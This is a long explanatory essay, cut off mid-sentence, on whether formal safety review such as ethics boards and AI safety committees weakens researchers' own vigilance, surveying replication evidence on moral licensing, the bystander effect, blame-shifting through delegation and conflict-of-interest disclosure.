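# Does formal safety review weaken researchers' own sense of responsibility for harm?

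## What formal review does and what it might displace

Formal safety review is a required process in which people other than a project's authors judge its risks and can approve, change or stop it. Suppose an engineer is working on a system that a safety committee approved a month ago. Late in a test run, she notices that the system has been writing to a folder it has no reason to use. This may be harmless, and checking would take a day. The committee's members know more about safety than she does, and they have already approved the system. She carries on without checking. Would she have checked if there had been no committee?

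Institutions set up safety review because researchers can miss the dangers of their own work or have reasons to play them down. Critics suspect that researchers may look for harm less once judging it is someone else's job.

### The steps of a review

Procedures differ, but the sequence is much the same everywhere. Researchers submit a description of the work, its risks and their precautions. Reviewers ask questions, often set conditions, and then approve or refuse the project. Some form of follow-up comes later. In the United States, an investigator planning a clinical trial submits a protocol to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people that reviews research on human subjects. Other countries call it a research ethics committee. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes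 for Congress, the board considers whether the study minimises risk, gives people enough information to decide whether to take part, and selects them fairly. The board reviews studies above minimal risk again at least once a year, and the investigator has to keep it informed in between.

Until the follow-up stage, reviewers mostly judge a document. The engineer comes across the odd folder afterwards, when no reviewer is present, and the committee will hear of it only if she investigates and reports it. Review therefore depends on this kind of alertness, which it may be weakening.

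The evidence comes from IRBs and three other settings. Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) review laboratory work with recombinant DNA and dangerous organisms. Responsible AI teams work within companies to find and reduce harms from the companies' AI products. Specialists at AI laboratories judge whether a new model is safe enough to use or release. They sometimes base this judgment on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewers' power varies a good deal, and a team that can only advise is a borderline case of formal review.

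### Responsibility, vigilance and accountability

Felt responsibility is a person's sense that preventing a harm is their own job and that they would be answerable for it. *When ownership stakes pull in different directions*, a 2026 paper on employee share ownership, describes it as an internalised state that a formal position does not produce by itself, and says people also need to believe that their actions can influence what happens. A review committee that takes over the decision may leave the engineer believing, perhaps correctly, that what she does makes little difference.

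Vigilance is what a person does to find and prevent harm, including looking, checking, reporting and stopping work. It usually goes with felt responsibility, but a person can have one without the other. An engineer may worry about a system all night without knowing where to look for the fault, or may open every log only because a manager counts how many are opened.

Legal or official accountability means having to answer for one's actions under the law, a contract or an institution's rules. People also have their own expectations about whether they will have to answer, and these may be wrong. *How Does Accountability Exacerbate Job Burnout in the Public Sector?*, a 2025 study of safety regulators in China, uses the term "felt accountability" for the expectation that one may have to explain one's actions to an audience that matters, and that consequences will follow. An approval could lower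 felt accountability without changing official accountability.

### Crowding out and crowding in

Crowding out here means a fall in felt responsibility or vigilance caused by the existence of formal review. It has three main proposed mechanisms. In moral licensing, people behave less well after doing something that earns them moral credit, such as submitting to review. In diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less obliged to act because others could act too. In a compliance mindset, people ask "is this allowed?" instead of "could this hurt someone?" Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, complain that research ethics has become a "tick box" exercise for some.

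Formal review could also increase researchers' felt responsibility or vigilance, an effect called crowding in. For example, a reviewer's question can alert a researcher to a danger they had not considered. In 1996 GAO judged that the visible activity of review boards had made researchers more aware of ethical standards and had deterred abuses, though it conceded that little data measured the effectiveness of the protections directly. The anthropologist Cris Shore (2024), in *The bureaucratization of ethical integrity*, argues that regulation sometimes shifts responsibility for ethical conduct onto the committee and pushes applicants into guessing what it wants to hear. He also reports that Michael Herzfeld, a fellow critic of ethics committees, does not deny their value in reminding researchers that their actions have consequences. Shore draws on his own dealings with committees and on colleagues'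 accounts, and does not measure what researchers did afterwards. Both effects could well occur in the same researcher, who might pay more attention to the risks on the form but less to other risks.

Crowding out does not have to make a project less safe overall. Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that if one inspector catches 70% of faults, a second who is equally good and fully independent raises the joint figure to 91%. If the first inspector puts in less effort because there is a second, and catches only 40%, the two together still catch 82%, which is worse than 91% but better than 70%. This benefit disappears when only one of them can see the fault. No committee member will open the engineer's log, so if her own rate falls from 70% to 40%, no one else will catch the additional faults she misses.

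### Three things that look like crowding out

Some people never felt responsible for harm, so formal review cannot have displaced that feeling in them. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that developers of AI systems thought of harm mainly as physical harm, ignored social and emotional effects, and passed the main responsibility to the user. If such developers worked at a company with an ethics board, an observer might wrongly blame the board for their attitude.

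Others feel responsible but fail to change anything, or suffer for trying. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people working on ethics inside technology companies and found that they took significant personal risks when they spoke out about potential harms. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024), one industry researcher described how layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising such harms with their managers. From outside, this silence is hard to tell from indifference, but people who keep quiet out of fear need protection, and lecturing them on personal responsibility will do little to help.

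A third group cites an approval only after somebody complains. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted about 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, to study how well language models persuade. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers responded to criticism by arguing that the university's ethics committee had reviewed and approved their approach. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply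 fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that this advice was not binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own project.

This is blame shifting, in which people move responsibility to whoever made or approved a decision, and each side tried it on the other. It is weak evidence of crowding out. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the team had told the moderators that it read every comment to make sure it was harmless, which is a kind of vigilance. But 404 Media reported that the team's instructions to the AI that profiled Reddit users falsely stated that those users had consented. The team also broke the forum's rules against the committee's advice, so it seems doubtful that trust in the committee guided its actions. Nobody knows what the team would have done without a committee.

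### What a direct test would need

To detect crowding out, a researcher has to compare how the same people, or comparable people, behave with and without review. For example, two hundred engineers could work on the same project, which contains several planted faults. The researcher tells some of them, chosen at random, that a safety committee has approved the project, and tells the others nothing about a committee. The researcher then records how long each engineer spends checking, which logs they open, how many faults they report and whether anyone stops the run, and afterwards asks each engineer whose job it was to prevent harm. Completed forms do not count as vigilance, because people under review fill them in whether or not anyone is looking for faults.

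Cymek used a similar design, but with a different kind of second check. Volunteers searched images for rare targets in a task that imitated reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in teams of two, one inspecting after the other. Cymek measured effort (time spent and area searched) separately from results (targets found and false alarms). When the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, there was no sign of slackening, and people in teams searched longer and covered more of the image than people working alone. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time than the first inspectors but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, so counting only the targets would have missed the drop in effort. In both experiments, the teams detected more targets than the solo inspectors.

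The analogy with formal review is loose. Cymek's inspectors were peers doing the same task, whereas a committee has authority over the people it reviews, reads about the work without doing it, and usually reviews it before it begins.

The comparison is harder to arrange inside real institutions. Where review is compulsory, there is no unreviewed group. US rules exempt some work, such as research with anonymous surveys, but this is little help because those researchers have less to be vigilant about than researchers testing a drug. Serious harms are rare, so counting them takes years. People who must report problems to a committee will also report more of them, even if they look no harder for them.

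Federal agencies oversee about 2,300 IRBs, but GAO found that the agencies had not assessed how well the boards protect people. No validated measures exist, and it is difficult to separate a board's contribution from that of the sponsor, the institution or the investigator. GAO asked the agencies to develop ways to measure the boards' effectiveness. After the health department reported its progress in June 2024, GAO listed that recommendation as only partially addressed. Among other things, GAO suggested sending boards mock protocols to see whether they spot the ethical problems. That would be a useful test of the boards, but it would not show whether researchers who submit real protocols have stopped looking for ethical problems themselves.

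Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product roles. One manager reasoned much as the engineer did: "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." He cannot know, though, how he would behave without those colleagues. In the survey, however, respondents whose companies had a policy on generative AI had between 2 and 14 times the odds of reporting each of eight responsible practices, from protecting private data to adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). That looks like crowding in, but companies with policies probably also differ from others in money, staff and outlook, and a policy may require some of the practices, such as training.

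### Effect sizes and publication bias

Because field evidence is so thin, much of the argument rests on psychology experiments, which usually report their results as effect sizes. The most common effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary around the average. If engineers without a committee find 10 planted faults on average, engineers with one find 9, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. When d is 0.2, about 58% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. When d is 0.5, about 69% do. A similar measure, g, corrects d for small samples. Some papers instead report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0.2 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.4 when the groups are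 the same size.

Cymek planned for only enough participants to detect large differences between groups, so a modest loss of effort in the first experiment could have gone unnoticed.

Published effects tend to be too large, partly because of publication bias, the preference of journals to print and researchers to submit statistically significant results. A result is significant, roughly, if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. An experiment with 20 people in each group needs an observed d of about 0.64 to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.2, most such experiments will miss that threshold and go unpublished, and any that reach it in the expected direction will overstate the effect at least threefold. Researchers inflate published effects further when they try several analyses and report only the one that reached significance.

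The distortion is large in practice. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* cites a project that repeated 28 psychology studies and found a median effect size (d) of 0.15, down from 0.60 in the original studies. Registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before anyone collects data, provide another check. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, against 96% of papers without a plan registered in advance. Some of that gap could arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they already doubt, but a 96% success rate is still hard to believe.

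A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one estimate, inherits any bias in those studies. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* compares these estimates with replications in which many laboratories run the same experiment. When the laboratories commit in advance to publishing whatever they find, their result is generally the safer estimate of an effect's size, although it covers only the version of the experiment they ran.

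## Whether approval works as a moral licence

The engineer who ignores the odd folder may feel that she has already done her share for safety. She described the risks, answered the committee's questions and accepted its conditions, so she may think it unfair to be asked for another day of checking. That would be moral licensing, with the committee's approval as the licence. Psychologists have tested moral licensing in more than a hundred experiments. The early results seemed reliable, but many have since failed to replicate, and the best remaining evidence is for people who know they are being watched.

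### Credits and credentials

Researchers explain moral licensing in two ways. On the credit account, good deeds build up moral credit that offsets a later bad deed, which the person still recognises as bad while doing it. On the credential account, a good record changes how the later act looks. For example, a manager who has just rejected racist statements can prefer a white applicant and feel sure that prejudice had nothing to do with it.

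An engineer drawing on credits would see the skipped check as a lapse she had earned. If she relied on credentials, she would see no lapse, because she has shown herself to be careful and so must have had a good reason to move on. Credentials should work best when the later act is ambiguous, whereas credits should cover even a plain wrong. Leaving a folder unexamined when nobody has ordered a check is very ambiguous, so she seems more likely to rely on credentials. Their effect would also be harder to correct, since she would see nothing to correct.

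### The original experiments and their replications

Most of this research goes back to *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In its first experiment, about 200 Princeton students completed a survey. One group judged five statements about "most women", such as "Most women are not really smart". Another group judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a third group saw no statements. Everyone then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to negotiate with building contractors. They rated whether the job suited a man or a woman on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured a man.

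The "most women" group rejected more of the statements (4.15 out of five on average, against 2.49). It then leaned further towards a man, with an average of 4.8, against 4.3 in the "some women" group and 4.5 in the group that saw no statements. Only the men showed the effect. To test whether reading sexist statements had made sexist answers easier to give, Monin and Miller asked 39 more men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. Among these men the wording made no difference.

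In the second experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. Four were always white men, while the outstanding applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for others. The students then rated either the cement job or a post in a police force with racist officers. Those whose outstanding applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned more towards a man or a white person for the second job (4.8 versus 4.4). Monin and Miller pointed out that picking the best-qualified candidate is poor evidence of an open mind, yet it seemed to be enough to act as a licence. If so, filling in a risk form might act as one too.

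The third experiment tested whether the licence depends on an audience that knows about the earlier choice. Some students did both tasks for the same experimenter. Others got the police question from a second experimenter, who would not know what they had chosen in the first task. Both groups favoured a white officer about equally (4.9 and 4.8), and more than a group without credentials did (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly reassure people about themselves. The three groups had only 30 students in total, too few to settle the question.

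Larger studies have found much weaker effects. A project in which many laboratories repeated the sexist-statements experiment, with 3,134 people in total, did find licensing, but with a d of 0.15, compared with 0.87 originally. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second experiment with 932 Americans recruited online, following a plan that Chambers (2023) had accepted in *Revisiting moral licensing* before anyone collected data. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08, depending on who was excluded). For gender it was reversed (−0.50 to −0.38), so people who had been able to pick a woman first were less inclined to favour a man afterwards. Ethan Meyers, who reviewed the plan, also objected that the original experiment had never measured whether credentials changed how people interpreted the later preference, as the credential account says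 they do.

Moral credentials have failed to license bias in other studies too. Effron helped to show in 2009 that endorsing Barack Obama licensed some Americans to favour white people over Black people. In *Moral credentials and the 2020 democratic presidential primary*, Giurge, Lin and Effron did not find the same pattern with female candidates in two large experiments, the first with 2,143 people.

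The best-known experiment on moral credits had people write about themselves using words such as "generous" and then measured how much they gave to charity. The reported effects were around 0.6, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the experiment with 105, 150 and 940 people and found no licensing in any of the three studies (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2014). Pooling the old and new results gave a d of 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

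### How the estimate shrank

In 2015 the evidence as a whole still seemed to support moral licensing. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. However, the studies averaged only about 80 people each, and the published ones showed larger effects than the unpublished ones.

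Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for unpublished studies in two ways. The first method compares each study's effect with its margin of error. If small, imprecise studies show systematically larger effects than big ones, small studies that found no effect probably went unpublished. The method then extrapolates to what a perfectly precise study would find, which gave an estimate of −0.05. The second method estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published and adjusts the average effect accordingly, which gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first estimate might be too low and the second too high.

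Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, objected instead that earlier meta-analyses had included only studies whose authors predicted licensing, and had left out research showing that one good deed can lead to another. Much of that research uses the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. In one such experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

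Ferguson and colleagues combined both kinds of study, with 217 effects from 31,242 people. A good deed reliably led to licensing only when experimenters measured bad behaviour, such as cheating (g = 0.25). It reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others (g = 0.44 in the opposite direction). Safety review might make researchers less vigilant, but vigilance is a good behaviour, and Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable licensing when experimenters measured good behaviour. A committee that asks for one small safety test might even make the researcher readier to run a bigger one later, as in the foot-in-the-door studies. But researchers usually cannot refuse the first request, as people in those studies could.

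The result least favourable to moral licensing comes from a doctoral seminar at Berkeley. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues repeated a random selection of published experiments with samples two and a half times as large. They examined 25 findings. Licensing appeared in 73% of the originals but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed people behaving consistently, and 72% showed no effect. The typical original experiment had about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size the replication found. However, the team repeated only experiments that could run online, which may have greatly affected the results.

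### Whether anyone is watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, propose that licensing is about reputation. Keeping a good reputation takes less effort than building one, so people who have impressed an audience can relax a little in front of it. Someone alone at a computer has no audience. If this is right, licensing disappeared because psychologists moved their experiments from the laboratory to the internet, rather than because their studies got better. Rotella and Barclay, two of the paper's authors, had failed to reproduce a licensing result in 2020.

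To test the idea, the team gathered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and had two coders sort them by how closely participants were observed. Participants who were alone or online counted as unobserved. Those who shared a room with other people, but whose answers nobody looked at, counted as somewhat observed. Those who answered directly to an experimenter or knew that someone would see their responses counted as explicitly observed. The team had preregistered its prediction that the effect would be larger under observation.

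| Observation | Effects | People | g before correction | g after correction for publication bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.00) |
| Some | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 (0.00 to 0.79) |

After the correction, which averages over 36 statistical models, the licensing effect disappears except when participants are explicitly observed. In that case it would be medium-sized, with a g of 0.51. In the earlier example of engineers looking for planted faults, where the standard deviation was 4, engineers would find about two fewer faults each, on average.

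Rotella and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For observed participants, the data fit an effect about nine times better. For unobserved participants, they fit no effect better, by a factor of about nine in the paper's summary table but about three in its text.

However, the result for observed participants comes from only eleven effects and 546 people, or about 50 people per effect. An experiment with 25 people in each group needs a d of roughly 0.57 to reach significance, so the uncorrected average of 0.65 is close to what small experiments would show if only the significant results were published. The analysis found only weak signs of publication bias in this group, but a test based on eleven effects has little power to detect it. The corrected interval runs from no effect to a large one. When the team repeated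 the analysis under six other sets of starting assumptions, five still supported licensing and one gave slight evidence against it.

No one randomly assigned experiments to be observed or unobserved, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Rotella and colleagues partly addressed this by analysing observation, location and publication status together, and explicit observation was still associated with larger effects. They also found that among unobserved participants, licensing was larger in person (0.25) than online (0.06). They took this as further support for the idea that observation increases licensing, since a laboratory has more reminders of other people. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and neither figure is corrected for publication bias. An experiment that randomly varied whether the same people had an audience would be far more convincing.

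The meta-analysis provides little support for the credential account. On that account, licensing should have been stronger where the later act was more ambiguous, but the estimates for the most and least ambiguous acts (0.27 and 0.18) did not differ reliably.

If the reputation account is correct, licensing should depend on which of a researcher's actions the reviewers can see. They see her application, and may later see her progress report or hear her answers at a follow-up meeting. Having already made a good impression, she might well become a little less careful in the report and the meeting. But the reviewers don't see whether she reads her logs, and for private checks like this the best estimate of the licensing effect is about zero. Only Monin and Miller's third experiment suggests that credentials earned with one audience carry over to another that doesn't know about them, and even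 in that experiment participants' answers were going to be read by someone.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The closest laboratory parallel to declaring a risk to a committee is declaring a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had a better view. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high, and some of those advisers had to tell the estimators about this incentive.

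Advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and estimators did not discount it enough to make up the difference. One explanation is that disclosing made advisers feel morally licensed to exaggerate. That comes close to crowding out, if having to declare the conflict made them feel less responsible for giving fair advice.

A second explanation is that advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect listeners to discount their advice, which does not require a moral licence. Cain and colleagues thought in 2005 that both mechanisms were at work, and they examined each in follow-up experiments reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). A researcher could similarly overstate a project's safety to a committee, assuming that reviewers discount everything they read. But skipping a check after approval has no such strategic purpose, so of the two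 explanations, only licensing applies there.

Deck and Tracy's later study, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experiments disagree, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works well mainly in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They expect less benefit in medicine, where a biased doctor may be sincere. A duty to declare could also help before anyone declares anything, because a researcher might redesign an experiment to avoid having a hazard to report. This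 would be a form of crowding in.

The parallel with safety review breaks down because the warning goes to different people. In the coin-jar experiment it goes to the person who stands to lose, who has little else to go on and can only guess how far to adjust. In safety review it goes to a committee that can ask questions, impose conditions or refuse, and the people at risk may never hear of it. It is hard to say whether this makes a researcher feel more or less responsible. Reviewers who push back could keep her alert to the danger, but reporting it to people with the power to deal with it might reduce her sense of responsibility more than warning a stranger would.

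### A compulsory process and someone else's verdict

Formal review is an unpromising source of moral credit, partly because it is compulsory. People reserve praise for acts that go beyond what others expect or demand, as the title of *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (2024) indicates. Researchers may apply the same standard to themselves and take little credit for submitting a form that the project cannot start without. Monin and Miller's second experiment suggested that people take credit even for a choice that was almost forced on them, but Xiao and colleagues could not reproduce it. A researcher who does more than the rules require, for instance by asking for an extra review, has a better claim to moral credit. If licensing occurs at all, it should therefore be stronger after voluntary than after compulsory review.

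The second feature is that the approval is somebody else's judgement. Monin and Miller deliberately studied people who supplied the evidence of their own virtue, and set aside cases in which another person supplied it. Some later work suggests that people can also gain credentials through others. *Moral Credentialing by Association* (Bradley-Geist, King and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies of credentials that people gain through their relationships with members of racial minorities, particularly close relationships that they chose themselves. Few researchers have a close relationship of their own choosing with their review committee, so these findings may not apply to its approval.

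Thanks from a superior may be closer to approval. *Speaking up, acting out* (2026) reports that employees who raised ethical concerns at work felt they had earned moral credit, and were then more inclined to behave unethically. The link was strongest among those whose supervisors expressed more gratitude and who felt less accountable. The finding therefore applies better to an engineer who is warmly thanked for flagging a hazard during review than to one who only has her form approved. It is new and, given the poor replication record of licensing results, deserves some suspicion until someone repeats it.

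None of this work tests approval itself. Rotella and colleagues pooled experiments and sorted them by how the experimenter created the licence. Participants imagined a good deed, wrote about moral words, stated a good intention, recalled something good they had done, or actually did something good. No other person or committee judged and approved their plans. Applying the results to safety review is therefore an extrapolation, and a large one, because the experiments mostly measured things like donations, cheating and hiring preferences rather than the search for faults.

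Even if a field study found that approved researchers check less for harm, the result would be hard to interpret. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (2012) reports that people who expect to do something dubious seek credentials beforehand. Where review is optional, researchers with risky plans might seek approval for the same reason, in which case the review would not have caused their later carelessness.

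Trust is an even simpler explanation. Approval from competent reviewers is a reason to think a project is safer, so a researcher who checks less because of it may be using her time sensibly. The product manager told Smith and colleagues that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the work already, and did not say that he felt entitled to take less care.

An experiment could separate moral licensing from trust in the reviewers by giving engineers two unrelated projects. A committee approves the first project for a randomly chosen half of them, and the other half hear nothing. Everyone then searches the second project for planted faults, knowing that no committee has looked at it, so trust in the reviewers gives them no reason to search less carefully. If the engineers who received approval still search less carefully than the others, the approval is working as a licence.

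## What happens when others share the job of preventing harm

The engineer may also leave the odd folder alone because other people could catch a problem with it. The committee has examined the project, her colleagues can open the same logs, and someone will probably look at the system again before release. This is diffusion of responsibility, and it has stronger experimental support than moral licensing. Its effect on safety depends on whether the others catch enough to make up for what she misses.

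### Bystanders

Research on the subject began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had watched and done nothing, but later researchers have questioned that account. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suggested three reasons a witness might not act. Witnesses share the responsibility for helping, they share the blame for not helping, and if they cannot see one another, each may assume that somebody else has already called the police. An engineer whose project has a safety committee could reason in all three ways.

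To test the idea, Darley and Latané put each student alone in a room to discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student in the room could not find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

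| Other bystanders, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure. Among those who thought four others were listening, 38% never did. Many of these students had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were hardly indifferent. Darley and Latané had the impression that they were still deciding whether to help.

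The experiment measured the students' behaviour, and their sense of responsibility is inferred from it. When asked, they said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. An engineer might just as sincerely deny that a committee's approval had affected her, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers whether review has made them less careful.

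Darley and Latané deliberately kept the experimenter, the person most obviously in charge, out of the discussion, whereas a review committee includes people with official responsibility, whose presence might well make others readier to hold back. The experiment came closest to testing this in a version where the other listener claimed to be a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five students in that version reported the seizure. But five is a very small group, and as Darley and Latané pointed out, anybody can go and find an experimenter. Working out why a program is writing to the wrong folder takes skill, so the engineer has more reason to leave it to an expert.

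Later experiments mostly show that people help less when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effects from more than 7,700 people and found an average g of −0.35, between small and medium. The true effect may be smaller, since the studies date from the 1960s to 2010, when psychologists seldom preregistered their studies. Fischer and colleagues also used a statistical model that treats all the studies as estimates of a single effect, which doesn't fit well with their finding that the effect's size depends on the situation.

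The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an earlier experiment led by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with someone else. When he was large and powerful, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and are more agitated by it, which makes them readier to act.

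A file in the wrong folder does not look like a dangerous emergency. Early signs of technical trouble are often this minor, so diffusion of responsibility may be strongest at the stage when a check would do the most good. But the effect was also weaker when the bystanders were not strangers to one another, and the engineer presumably knows her colleagues, though she may never have met the committee.

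### Whether anyone helps

The victim needs only one person to help. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that somebody helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Darley and Latané used this formula to estimate what would have happened if all the listeners had been real. At the rates in the table, the victim's chance of getting help before his voice cuts out is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the extra listeners almost exactly make up for each one being less likely to help.

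Having more bystanders does not make up for each one's delay in responding. By Darley and Latané's calculation, a seizure victim would have had about a 50% chance of receiving help within 45 seconds from a single listener, and no chance from a group of five. After the first minute, the chance was high for groups of every size. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore more dangerous when harm develops quickly.

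Outside the laboratory, someone seems more likely to intervene when more bystanders are present. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Intervening meant making calming gestures, blocking or pulling away an aggressor, consoling a victim or giving practical help. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

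This is compatible with the bystander effect. An average of 16 bystanders were present, and if 16 people each had only a 14% chance of helping, independently of one another, the victim would have a 91% chance of being helped. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether the same people would have been more likely to step in if they had been the only bystander. They also warn that their footage came from city centres full of bars and restaurants, and that their non-experimental study cannot establish that larger crowds caused the extra help.

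Everyone near a street fight can see it, so each new arrival is another potential helper. But if a safety committee never sees the engineer's log, adding five people to the committee adds no potential helpers. The larger committee could still make the engineer feel less responsible if she assumes it covered more.

### Passing on the decision

Bystanders have no formal authority over one another, whereas a committee makes a decision that would otherwise be the researcher's. Economists have studied how handing a decision to someone else affects blame.

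In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students played in groups of four with 20 points, which were worth money. The first player could divide the points fairly, five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the other two. In some versions, the first player could instead leave the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two potential losers could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure whom the losers held responsible.

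| Who made the unfair choice | Average taken from first player | Average taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the first delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to another person shifted most of the punishment to that person. In a separate version of the game, delegating to a die also shifted some punishment away from the first player, but much less. Even when the first player could only choose the fair split or delegate, so that delegating was the only way to get the unfair split, the losers took just 1.53 points from the first player for delegating.

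The players seem to have expected this. The share of first players who delegated rose from 17% when the losers could not punish anyone to 56% when they could. Delegating also earned the first player the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the losers did not punish it more over time.

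Bartling and Fischbacher explain the deductions with a measure of responsibility. When the bad outcome occurs, each player's responsibility is the share of the total increase in its probability that the player caused. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on players' intentions.

By the same measure, a strict committee would take on more of the blame for a harmful project it approved than one that approves almost everything. Suppose a risky project cannot go ahead until a researcher submits it, and the committee approves 95% of such projects. Submitting the project raises its chance of going ahead from zero to 95%, and approval adds only the last five percentage points, so nearly all the responsibility stays with the researcher. If the committee approves only 20%, submission adds 20 points and approval adds the other 80. Nobody appears to have tested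 whether people really judge researchers and committees this way.

The experiment is about blame from others, which a person can escape while still feeling guilty. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) comes closer to measuring how delegation affects conduct. Participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. As Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation, the person who delegates feels less responsible, and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

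Review could leave the same gap if researchers think the committee has judged the risk and the committee thinks researchers must manage it. But an agent who wants to be hired has a reason to give clients what they want, whereas a committee's job includes rejecting proposals. The comparison therefore fits best where a company chooses and pays its own reviewers. It is also weaker because researchers keep working after the committee decides, while the first player in these games has nothing left to do after delegating.

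### When one person's choice seems to change nothing

People may also take less care because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the outcome no longer depends on them. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed, or take nothing and save it. Others decided in groups of eight, without communicating, and if even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice would die. The participants learned only afterwards that the mice had been bred for research but were not needed, and that the laboratory would otherwise have killed them all.

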